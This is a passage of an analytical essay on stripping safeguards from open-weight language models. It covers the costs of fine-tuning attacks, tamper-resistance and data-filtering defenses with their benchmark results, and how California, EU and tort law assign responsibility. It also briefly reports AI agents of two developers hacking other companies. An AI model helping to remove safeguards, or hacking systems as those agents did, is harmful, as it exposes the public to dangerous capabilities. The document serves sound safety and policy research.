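Even a perfect safeguard would only work for a while. Suppose a model cost $20 million to build and its safeguard cost just as much to strip. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, someone could train an equivalent model two years later for $200,000 instead of stripping the original. If it falls threefold a year, the equivalent would cost $2.2 million. Developers can therefore hope for weak resistance at most, which makes stripping too expensive for some attackers for some time.

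### Hardening a finished model

Henderson and colleagues' method has the developer rehearse the attack before releasing the model:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for a few steps on the task to be blocked.
2. Measure how well the altered copy performs that task.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same fine-tuning would produce a worse result, while continuing to train the model on a task it should keep.
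4. Repeat many times, and let the simulated attacker improve as well.

The researchers tried this on BERT-tiny, a language model with only a few million weights, using short professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify each person's profession but not their gender. They first had to replace every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even an untrained network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

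After 50,000 rounds of rehearsing attacks, the model was no easier to adapt to gender identification than an untrained network, regardless of how many examples the attacker had. It could still learn to identify professions. An older method, which tried to erase the information without rehearsing an attack, made almost no difference. Rehearsing attacks of 16 steps was enough to block attackers who took up to 1,000 steps.

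The data ratio fell to about one in this experiment, but BERT-tiny had only a small head start on a question with two possible answers, so the defense had little to remove. A large model's head start comes from trillions of tokens of text. The developer also had to know in advance which task to block and have examples of it. Henderson and colleagues did not test how much compute was needed, and left open whether a blocked model can still learn useful tasks other than the one they had trained it to keep.

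Tamirisa and colleagues applied the idea in 2024 to Llama 3 8B, which has more than a thousand times as many weights. Their method, TAR (for Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and rehearses attacks of 64 steps, for up to 750 rounds. In each round, the developer adjusts the weights to reduce a sum:

*a* × (danger remaining after the simulated attack) + *b* × (damage to ordinary abilities)

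Raising *a* increases resistance to stripping, and raising *b* preserves more of the model's usefulness. For biology and cybersecurity, the researchers set *a* to 4 and *b* to 1.

Tamirisa and colleagues also changed how the method measures the remaining danger. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the simulated attacker's errors as large as possible. In the larger model, this raised the errors sharply during the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the model so that an altered copy would spread its predictions for the next word as evenly as possible, which eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step.

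The researchers tested the hardened models with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice questions about each subject. Random guessing would score 25%. The last column shows scores on general knowledge outside that subject, without TAR and with it.

| Subject | No defense | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | Best other defense, after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
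|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The other defenses lost most of their effect after an attack, while TAR kept the models' answers close to random guesses. TAR also lowered the models' general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose users can switch to a competitor's model.

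TAR did much less to protect refusals, which are what stripping usually targets. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against the hardened model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one. The hardened model also scored 6.3 out of 10 on a conversation test, down from 8.1.

500 steps of training is very little compared with building a model. Even if each step processed 100,000 tokens, a generous estimate, the whole attack would use 50 million. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 300,000 times as many.

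### What outside testers found

Researchers who design a defense usually test it themselves, and tests by others tend to find it weaker. Casper and colleagues note that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside tests support resistance to only around several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Those two figures are in different units, because one training step usually processes several examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples would take about 310 steps, which is within the range that outside tests support. The difference in units may therefore explain some of the apparent exaggeration. But Casper and colleagues also say that outside testers have repeatedly undone safeguards, including some designed to resist alteration, within dozens of steps. The defenses that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge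 and fluency.

For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. An automated grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, while losing at most 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90.

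TAR lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76, more than any other defense in that comparison. But the hardened model scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some of that drop came from not answering in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer could get a similar reduction in danger by releasing a weaker model.

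Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defenses to three models. Two cut the Llama models' general scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but the models still gave harmful answers after an attack. Most of the other defenses made almost no difference.

This test is arguably harsh. Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful result an attacker could get after many attempts, and they used each defense with the settings from its original paper, though several were designed for weaker attackers. The defenses did better when they tuned two of them and used a much shorter attack with mostly harmless data. In the best case, the harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but on another model the same defense only lowered it from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 with or without tuning.

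A defense that stops only weak attacks could still prevent some of the accidental damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to safeguards, and it might discourage people who give up easily. It does much less against a determined attacker, who can strip the model and post it for everyone else.

The benchmark has gaps, too. Most of the models it tested had 8 billion weights or fewer. In preliminary tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as the small ones, but nobody has run the full set of attacks on a model the size of GLM-5.3. Hossain and colleagues also tested only defenses that make a model refuse, not models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data.

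### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known test of such models. They wanted a model that knows ordinary biology but little about the biology most relevant to weapons, so they filtered its training data in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list of 6,178. Over 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small language model then screened the rest and discarded those it classified as too close to the dangerous topics. In a stricter version, they skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, more than 8% of the total.

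Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. On difficult multiple-choice questions about the filtered topics, the unfiltered model got 43% right and the strictly filtered one got 35%. On a version of the test in which the models could not compare the possible answers, they scored 36% and 24%, and guessing would have scored about 25%. Filtering lowered average performance on general tests by only half a percentage point, much less than TAR did.

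Filtering was also cheap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the most compute-intensive version added 0.83% to the arithmetic needed for training. It occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, which is nearly a fifth of the 15,600 or so needed to train one model. The share of chip time is presumably higher than the share of arithmetic because the filtering left the chips idle much of the time. At $2 per GPU-hour, the filtering comes to about $5,800, and a developer can use the filtered text for more than one model.

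To test whether the filtering would hold up, researchers fine-tuned the models on text about the missing topics for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

The developers had trained each model on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times the 305 million used in this attack. To test whether stripping the safeguards could take as much training as building the model, O'Brien and colleagues would have had to continue the attack for 550 billion tokens.

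The true ratio for these models could be higher or lower. The attack had not succeeded against the filtered models when the test ended, so it might need many more tokens, which would lower the ratio. But O'Brien and colleagues caution that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. A better attack might succeed with far fewer tokens, which would raise the ratio.

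The ratio is also low partly because the models were trained on so little text. If a model trained on Meta's 15 trillion tokens resisted the same 305 million, the ratio would be about 49,000. Nobody knows whether filtered models become harder to alter when their developers train them for longer.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), O'Brien and colleagues attacked the model with four fine-tuning runs, which took about 17 hours in total on two chips. Each run therefore used about 8.5 GPU-hours and cost about $17 at $2 per GPU-hour, compared with about $31,000 to train the model.

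O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands, since the extra computing costs little. They argue that data could be the real obstacle. One research group spent more than $200,000 on harmless texts and test questions on related subjects. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think good fine-tuning data might require tens of thousands of dollars and much expert time from an attacker. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

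If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the compute ratio understates what filtering achieves. If the data cost $50,000, the attack would cost more than the $31,000 spent on training the model, and the ratio would fall below one. The developer's total leaves out data and staff costs, though, so the comparison isn't quite fair. For a model that cost $20 million, the ratio would still be 400. Whoever pays for the data can also share it. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data relates to the results.

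### Does filtering survive further tests?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) reexamined two of the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They concluded that removing information does not guarantee slow recovery, and that the measured advantage of filtering can disappear. Their attacks were far shorter than the original ones, and they limit their conclusion about these models to the runs they made. Still, a developer could not safely promise regulators or the public that a filtered model will resist a 10,000-step attack.

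Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data but set some aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on those documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They call this suppression.

They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to make each model as good at predicting such text as a model trained without a filter. Because they trained on about 20 tokens per weight, one can also work out the ratios:

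| Weights | Training tokens | Tokens to recover, filtering alone | Tokens to recover, with suppression | Ratio, filtering alone | Ratio, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 130,000 | 390,000 | 17,000 | 5,800 |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 120,000 | 470,000 | 37,000 | 9,500 |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 87,000 | 6,600 |
| 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 206,000 | 9,900 |

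Suppression tripled the number of tokens needed for the smallest model and increased it twentyfold for the largest. Glarou and Jaggi see this trend as promising, since developers of large models need a defense that gets stronger as models grow.

The ratios are less encouraging because larger models also took more text to train. With suppression, the ratio stayed between about 6,000 and 10,000 and did not improve steadily. With filtering alone, it got twelve times worse. Suppression is useful because it prevents this deterioration, but the largest of these models still needed only about 0.01% of its training tokens to recover. Glarou and Jaggi also used gentler suppression for that model, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

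Filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. A model may learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it can answer difficult medical questions. On medical questions, the suppressed models recovered more slowly than the filtered ones and were still behind when the tests ended. The models here were also much smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Even so, the difference is large enough that 10,000 steps can't be treated as the general strength of filtering.

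*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* provides similar evidence for specialized biological models, which work with protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Researchers removed viral proteins from the models' training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models took more compute to fine-tune, but they also take more compute to build, so that finding alone does not mean that stripping requires more compute relative to building as models grow.

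### What the defenses leave open

Filtering training data can limit what a model knows, but it does little to protect the model's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to alter. They suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. Stripping the refusals from a filtered model therefore costs no more than stripping them from any other model, though the stripped model should know less about the filtered subject.

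How much filtering helps depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues say that it seems to work better for entire scientific fields than for narrow topics, and that one attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. It is an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which draws on much of the same knowledge as defending a network. For a model like GLM-5.3, whose most worrying abilities are in cybersecurity, a developer might have to remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers.

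A user can also give a filtered model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the filtered topics and paired each with a passage from a scientific paper containing the answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. An extra safeguard added after training made the models much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defenses held when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

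O'Brien and colleagues reply that if an attacker can find the right passage, the model adds little, because the attacker could read it themselves. That is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, where the attacker needs help finding the right papers, understanding them and noticing what they leave out. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would remain less useful even with access to a library, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

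These defenses also hinder legitimate users. A hospital that downloaded one of Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models would have to overcome the same resistance as an attacker to teach it medicine. The damage also spreads to related subjects. Their largest suppressed model got worse at biology questions, though much less so than at medical ones, and its general knowledge declined slightly. A developer who hardens a model has to check that it can still learn the many useful tasks that nobody thought to include in the rehearsals. Developers will have to weigh these drawbacks whether they adopt a defense voluntarily or because the law requires one.

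AI agents may also reduce the expertise people need to strip a model. An agent that is good at machine-learning engineering could supply some of the experience that Anthropic's researchers had to gain when they stripped GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models are dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced actors. If agents can supply the expertise, that argument will depend mostly on the cost of compute, which was only a few thousand dollars for GLM-5.3.

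## How have laws used cost ratios to assign responsibility?

California's legislature and the European Commission have both used the amount of compute in a modification to decide who is responsible for the modified model. Both set the threshold at roughly a quarter to a third of the compute used to train the original. Stripping a model's safeguards can take as little as a millionth of that training compute, so the person who does it falls far below either threshold and takes on none of a developer's duties.

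These rules use the inverse of the cost ratio, expressing the modifier's compute as a fraction of the original compute. One third corresponds to a compute ratio of three, and one quarter to a ratio of four. The rules assign regulatory duties, such as testing a model and reporting incidents, while other laws determine who pays damages.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so none of its thresholds took effect.

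Early drafts could have made developers who published a model's weights liable for anything others later built on them. Wiener promised to clarify this. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he said a developer would not be liable for its model's effects once someone else had significantly fine-tuned it.

The June 2024 draft defined "significantly" as using more than 25% of the compute that trained the original model. Above that threshold, the result no longer counted as a derivative of the original, and the modifier became responsible for it. The blogger thezvi, who had suggested a similar fix, explained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that below 25%, the original developer has done most of the work and should still bear the consequences. He also argued that ending the developer's responsibility after any fine-tuning would be much like having no rules for open models, because their safety precautions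 are trivial to undo. Researchers have since found that stripping safeguards costs little, which supports that argument.

Someone who modifies a model can apply a percentage threshold only if they know the total. The draft therefore required developers who let others fine-tune a model to give those people enough information to work out whether they had exceeded the threshold.

By July the bill had replaced the percentage with a fixed amount of compute. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, described a version in which copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations remained derivatives of the original. The bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million, so the new threshold was about 30% of the original compute for the smallest covered models, close to the old percentage, but only 3% for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. A fixed amount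 also lets modifiers check whether they are below the threshold without knowing anything about the original training run.

In August, Wiener added a second condition, that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents this as further protection for the open-source ecosystem. Anyone who spent less was not a "developer" and had no obligations, and no government agency could change the figure. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener defended the bill by telling critics that the $100 million and $10 million thresholds would exempt most smaller startups.

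The $10 million condition would have made little difference at first. thezvi cites a rough estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million to $110 million in 2024. At those prices, reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost $21 million to $33 million, already more than $10 million. The condition would have offered protection later, since a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027 onward.

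### Who answered below California's line?

When a modification fell below the cost threshold, the original developer kept its duties. The final text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred it from releasing the model if such a risk existed. Its safety plan had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill expressly defined to include removing safeguards. A developer would therefore have had to consider what a stripped copy could do before publishing the weights.

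The duty to be able to shut a model down covered only copies the developer controlled. Harm did not count if it came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled it.

One clause in the final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $4,400 is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This was probably a drafting error, since the August summary describes the $10 million figure as relief for modifiers and does not mention relieving original developers of any duty. Even on the literal reading, the developer still had to assess the original model, including what others might do by modifying it, but a developer in court would surely have cited the clause.

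### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The chapter imposes duties only on the "provider", the person or organization that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act states that fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but does not specify when the person doing the fine-tuning becomes a provider.

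The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anyone who modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

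If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed amount replaces it:

- **Models with systemic risk:** a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk.
- **Other general-purpose models:** a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as the usual minimum for a general-purpose model.

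The fallback is usually stricter than the rule it replaces. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a third of that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who could not estimate the total would reach the fallback threshold with just over a quarter of that 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Commission chose a share over a fixed amount of compute to treat large and small models equally. Training on the same amount of text takes more compute in a larger model, so people modifying a large model would reach a fixed threshold with less text than people modifying a small one.

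The European Commission set the threshold high to spare ordinary fine-tuners. In its published answers about the guidelines, it says the threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. It concedes in the guidelines that few modifications may reach the threshold at present, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". A modifier who crosses it generally has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

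The Commission's method of counting compute makes the amount used to strip safeguards look even smaller. For models with systemic risk, providers count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but need not count compute for research that helps only by teaching people something. If the same approach applies to modifiers, most of the compute spent searching for a working method would not count. For GLM-5.3, the amount counted under the law might be closer to an experienced team's 600 GPU-hours than to the 2,200 that Anthropic's researchers used. The calculation also excludes wages, expertise and the cost of collecting data.

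### How far below the lines does stripping fall?

A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is roughly the smallest that SB 1047 would have covered. If stripping its safeguards took a millionth as much compute, that would be 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Rule | Compute at which the modifier takes over | Multiple of the stripping run | Who answers below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | More than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (25%) | 250,000 | Original developer |
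| SB 1047, final text | At least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing over $10 million | 300,000 | Original developer |
| EU guidelines, 2025 | More than 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (one-third) | 333,000 | Not stated; by implication the original provider |

The legal result is the same in a case that used much more compute. If GLM-5.3 took 6.4 million to 14.8 million GPU-hours to pretrain, a third of that is 2.1 million to 4.9 million, about 1,000 to 2,200 times what Anthropic's researchers used on their first attempt. Lowering the percentage slightly would not fix this. To cover that attempt, lawmakers would have to set the threshold at around 0.01% to 0.03% of the original compute, which would also cover a great deal of harmless fine-tuning.

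A $1 million effort to add new skills to gpt-oss would cost about 24% as much as OpenAI's original training run, just under the 25% line in California's June draft. An effort costing more than $1.4 million would cross the European line. Somebody who puts serious work into making a small model more capable can therefore cross both lines, while somebody who only removes its refusals can stay below them.

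The legal thresholds measure each party's share of compute, which is a reasonable guide to how much of a model's ability that party contributed. Someone who strips a model's safeguards contributes almost none of its ability.

The European rule could in principle still reach such a person, because the one-third figure is only an indicator. The legal test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk, and removing nearly all of a model's refusals looks like a significant change. But the Commission does not let a provider avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, since it treats the risk as present with or without them. A modifier could argue that, by the same reasoning, removing safeguards does not change the systemic risk. The Commission might answer that the amount of risk can change while the category stays the same. The guidelines are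 not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

A provider must also supply the model in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. A hobbyist who posts a stripped copy under a pseudonym may not meet that requirement.

### What stays with the original provider in Europe?

The guidelines do not state who is responsible for a modified model when the modifier stays below the threshold. The law firm Orrick concludes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that responsibility implicitly remains with the original provider, with a possible exception when the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not settle whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold.

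One of the Commission's reasons supports Orrick's reading. In its guidelines, the Commission justifies moving duties to a large-scale modifier partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a modification would change the systemic risk. Stripping safeguards is cheap, common and easy to foresee, so by the same reasoning it would remain in the original provider's risk assessment.

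The provider of a model with systemic risk must by law make that assessment throughout the model's life. It must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), comes close to addressing strip cost. It requires safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", gives fine-tuning attacks as an example, and requires companies to take into account how they release the model.

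No published safeguard would make a large open-weight model robust in that sense against a determined attacker. The code still allows open releases if the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that could do little harm even without its safeguards might meet that requirement. For a more dangerous model, the code lists withholding the weights at first as one possible measure.

The code also has companies compare the model's risks when its safeguards are in place with its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out, which is similar to measuring the safety gap. Their margin for error must allow for people deactivating the safeguards. After release they must monitor the model, for example by watching software repositories and public forums, where they would probably find stripped copies of it quickly.

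Orrick advises providers to protect themselves by contract, for instance by requiring customers to report their modifications. This suits identifiable commercial customers but not open weights, because the Act gives open-source exemptions only to models that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but it describes modification as a right without restrictions, so a developer whose license prohibited stripping safeguards might lose the exemptions.

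The exemptions are fairly narrow. Providers of qualifying open models do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. If the model has systemic risk, they lose all the exemptions.

Some of the strongest open models are close to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Rough estimates put pretraining at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GLM-5.3 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Post-training also counts under the EU rules and could push either model over. According to the European Commission's AI Act help desk, the provider of a model below the threshold is not expected to meet the safety duties unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk. Without that designation, nobody would have a duty under this part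 of the Act to consider what a copy stripped of its safeguards could do.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now demand information, test models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

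The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. In October, the Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The case concerns the developers' own agents, so it is unlikely to show how the Commission would treat a model whose safeguards an outsider had removed.

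### The American state laws that followed

California replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill is narrower than its predecessor and takes a "light-touch approach" built on transparency. The largest developers must publish a safety protocol and a report on each model they release, but the bill sets no specific standards for either. This approach has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care over derivatives.

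SB 53 applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting both the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning. It sets no percentage threshold for people who modify a model. The law does not cover someone who downloads a model and adds a millionth of its compute. On the estimate above, it also does not cover the developer of GLM-5.3, which used about a thirteenth of the threshold amount.

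New York and Illinois also focus on large companies. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A $500 million revenue threshold excludes almost everyone who posts stripped models, however much they spent on compute. Any effect on stripping would come through what the original developers publish and what their auditors ask about it.

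### Alternatives to a compute line

In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations rather than its actual risks. Critics of compute thresholds have mostly worried about loopholes other than the stripping of safeguards. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined how a developer might keep a model just below a regulatory threshold and then improve it by other means. They found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant performance gain, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. They therefore proposed counting fine-tuning above 15% toward the reporting threshold in a since-revoked US executive order.

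Their 15% is based on gains in ability, so it doesn't help with cases where someone strips a model's safeguards, which adds hardly any ability. But it suggests that the European threshold may be too high even for its own purpose of identifying modifications that change a model significantly.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, start from the risk a modifier creates. They point out that modifiers can raise risk either by improving a model's abilities or by compromising its safety features, and that both can make rules for the original developer ineffective. Only the first is likely to show up in a compute total. They consider three approaches:

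- **Regulate modifiers directly.** A regulator could require them to test for new dangers or report incidents, ideally limiting this to modifiers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. But modifiers are numerous, scattered around the world and often small, and may know too little about the original model to assess it.
- **Regulate the original developer.** It could have to install certain safeguards or limit what others can change. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but no developer can predict every modification. If its safeguards fail, the regulator may have no direct way to act against the modifier.
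- **Add no new regulation.** Governments could clarify how existing law on civil wrongs applies to modifiers, or publish voluntary guidance. This burdens people least and may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance first, adding some requirements about modification to any rules for original developers, and preparing narrow duties for modifiers in case those measures prove insufficient. Limiting modification is practical for closed models because the developer controls who can fine-tune them and how. For open-weight models, it would require either a much stronger safeguard than anyone has built or not publishing the model.

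Lawmakers could also define the forbidden act by its purpose. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill to criminalize AI models optimized to create child sexual abuse material. The offense does not depend on how much compute the maker used. A similar rule against stripping safeguards would apply whether the modification cost $5 or $5 million. It would need exceptions for legitimate security research. Regulators would also have to enforce it against anonymous uploaders in many countries, whereas the original developer is usually a company they can find.

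## Who should be liable when a stripped model does harm?

Someone who uses a stripped model to hurt people is liable for the harm, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The victim will then seek compensation from the person who stripped the model, the platform that hosted the copy or the developer that published the original. Because stripping is so cheap, the developer can hardly claim that it never expected anyone to do it. But to hold the developer liable, the victim would in most claims also have to show that it could reasonably have acted differently.

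Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, mainly governs claims for compensation. In the United States it consists largely of state court decisions, so it varies from state to state. Compute thresholds such as Europe's one-third rule do not settle these claims.

### How courts decide who pays

Most victims would allege negligence, meaning that someone caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care covers only *foreseeable* harm, which a sensible person in the same position would expect. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release, so a developer could not easily argue that stripping was unforeseeable. Voluntary safety documents may also count against developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not just common practice, which can give voluntary standards legal force. Z.ai helped write a framework that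 warns developers not to count on safety training after a release, and a victim's lawyer would surely quote it in a case about a later model.

An *intervening cause* is a later act by someone else that relieves the first person of responsibility. Suppose a garage leaves a customer's car unlocked with the key inside, and a thief takes it and runs somebody over. A court might blame only the thief, or it might also blame the garage, because the risk of theft is the reason not to leave a key in an unlocked car. American courts have disagreed about how far this reasoning extends to dangerous products such as guns, and most lawsuits against gun makers have failed. If a stripped model does harm, its original developer would cite two later decisions as intervening causes, one to remove the safeguards and one, perhaps by the same person, to do harm.

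Another approach, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed, puts the cost on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. The person who strips the model could avoid the harm by doing nothing, and would even save a few thousand dollars, but liability only influences people who expect to pay. An uploader who owns $50,000 and contributes to a $1 billion loss can lose at most 0.005% of what the victims lose, and nothing if nobody can identify them. A court that wants to prevent harm therefore has to consider who could avoid it cheaply among the people it can identify and make pay.

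Under the *Learned Hand test*, people are careless if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. That expected harm is the size of the loss multiplied by how much the precaution reduces the probability of that loss. The American judge Learned Hand set out the test in a 1947 case about whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving a barge unattended in New York Harbor.

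Suppose a training run costs $50 million and filtering dangerous biology out of the data adds 1%, or $500,000. If a stripped copy could cause a $1 billion loss, the developer has a duty to filter if doing so cuts the probability of that loss by more than 0.05 percentage points ($500,000 / $1 billion). A drop from 0.20% to 0.14% would be enough.

The answer depends on which costs are counted. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took nearly a fifth as much chip time as training. At a full fifth, filtering would cost $10 million and would have to cut the probability of harm by one percentage point. Lost usefulness should also count as a cost. If the filtered model were worth $5 million less to its users, the original threshold of 0.05 percentage points would rise to 0.55.

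How much a precaution lowers the probability of harm is much harder to estimate than what it costs. If a developer spends another $500,000 on training a model to refuse, and someone removes that training for $4,400 and posts the stripped model, the spending has hardly lowered the probability of a serious attack. The Hand test, which weighs a precaution's cost against the expected harm it prevents, may then not require the extra training. Cheap stripping therefore weakens the case for requiring more refusal training and strengthens the case for precautions that stripping does not undo, such as filtering the training data or keeping the weights private.

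A developer can also argue that an attacker would have used another company's model, so filtering its own would have changed nothing. If every developer makes that argument successfully, none of them is obliged to filter, even though the harm would be much less likely if they all did.

### Machines with their guards removed

The closest precedents concern industrial and farm machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1980), an employer had cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window of a plastic molding machine's safety gate to mold beads onto a continuous cord. A 17-year-old employee's hand went through the hole, and the machine crushed it.

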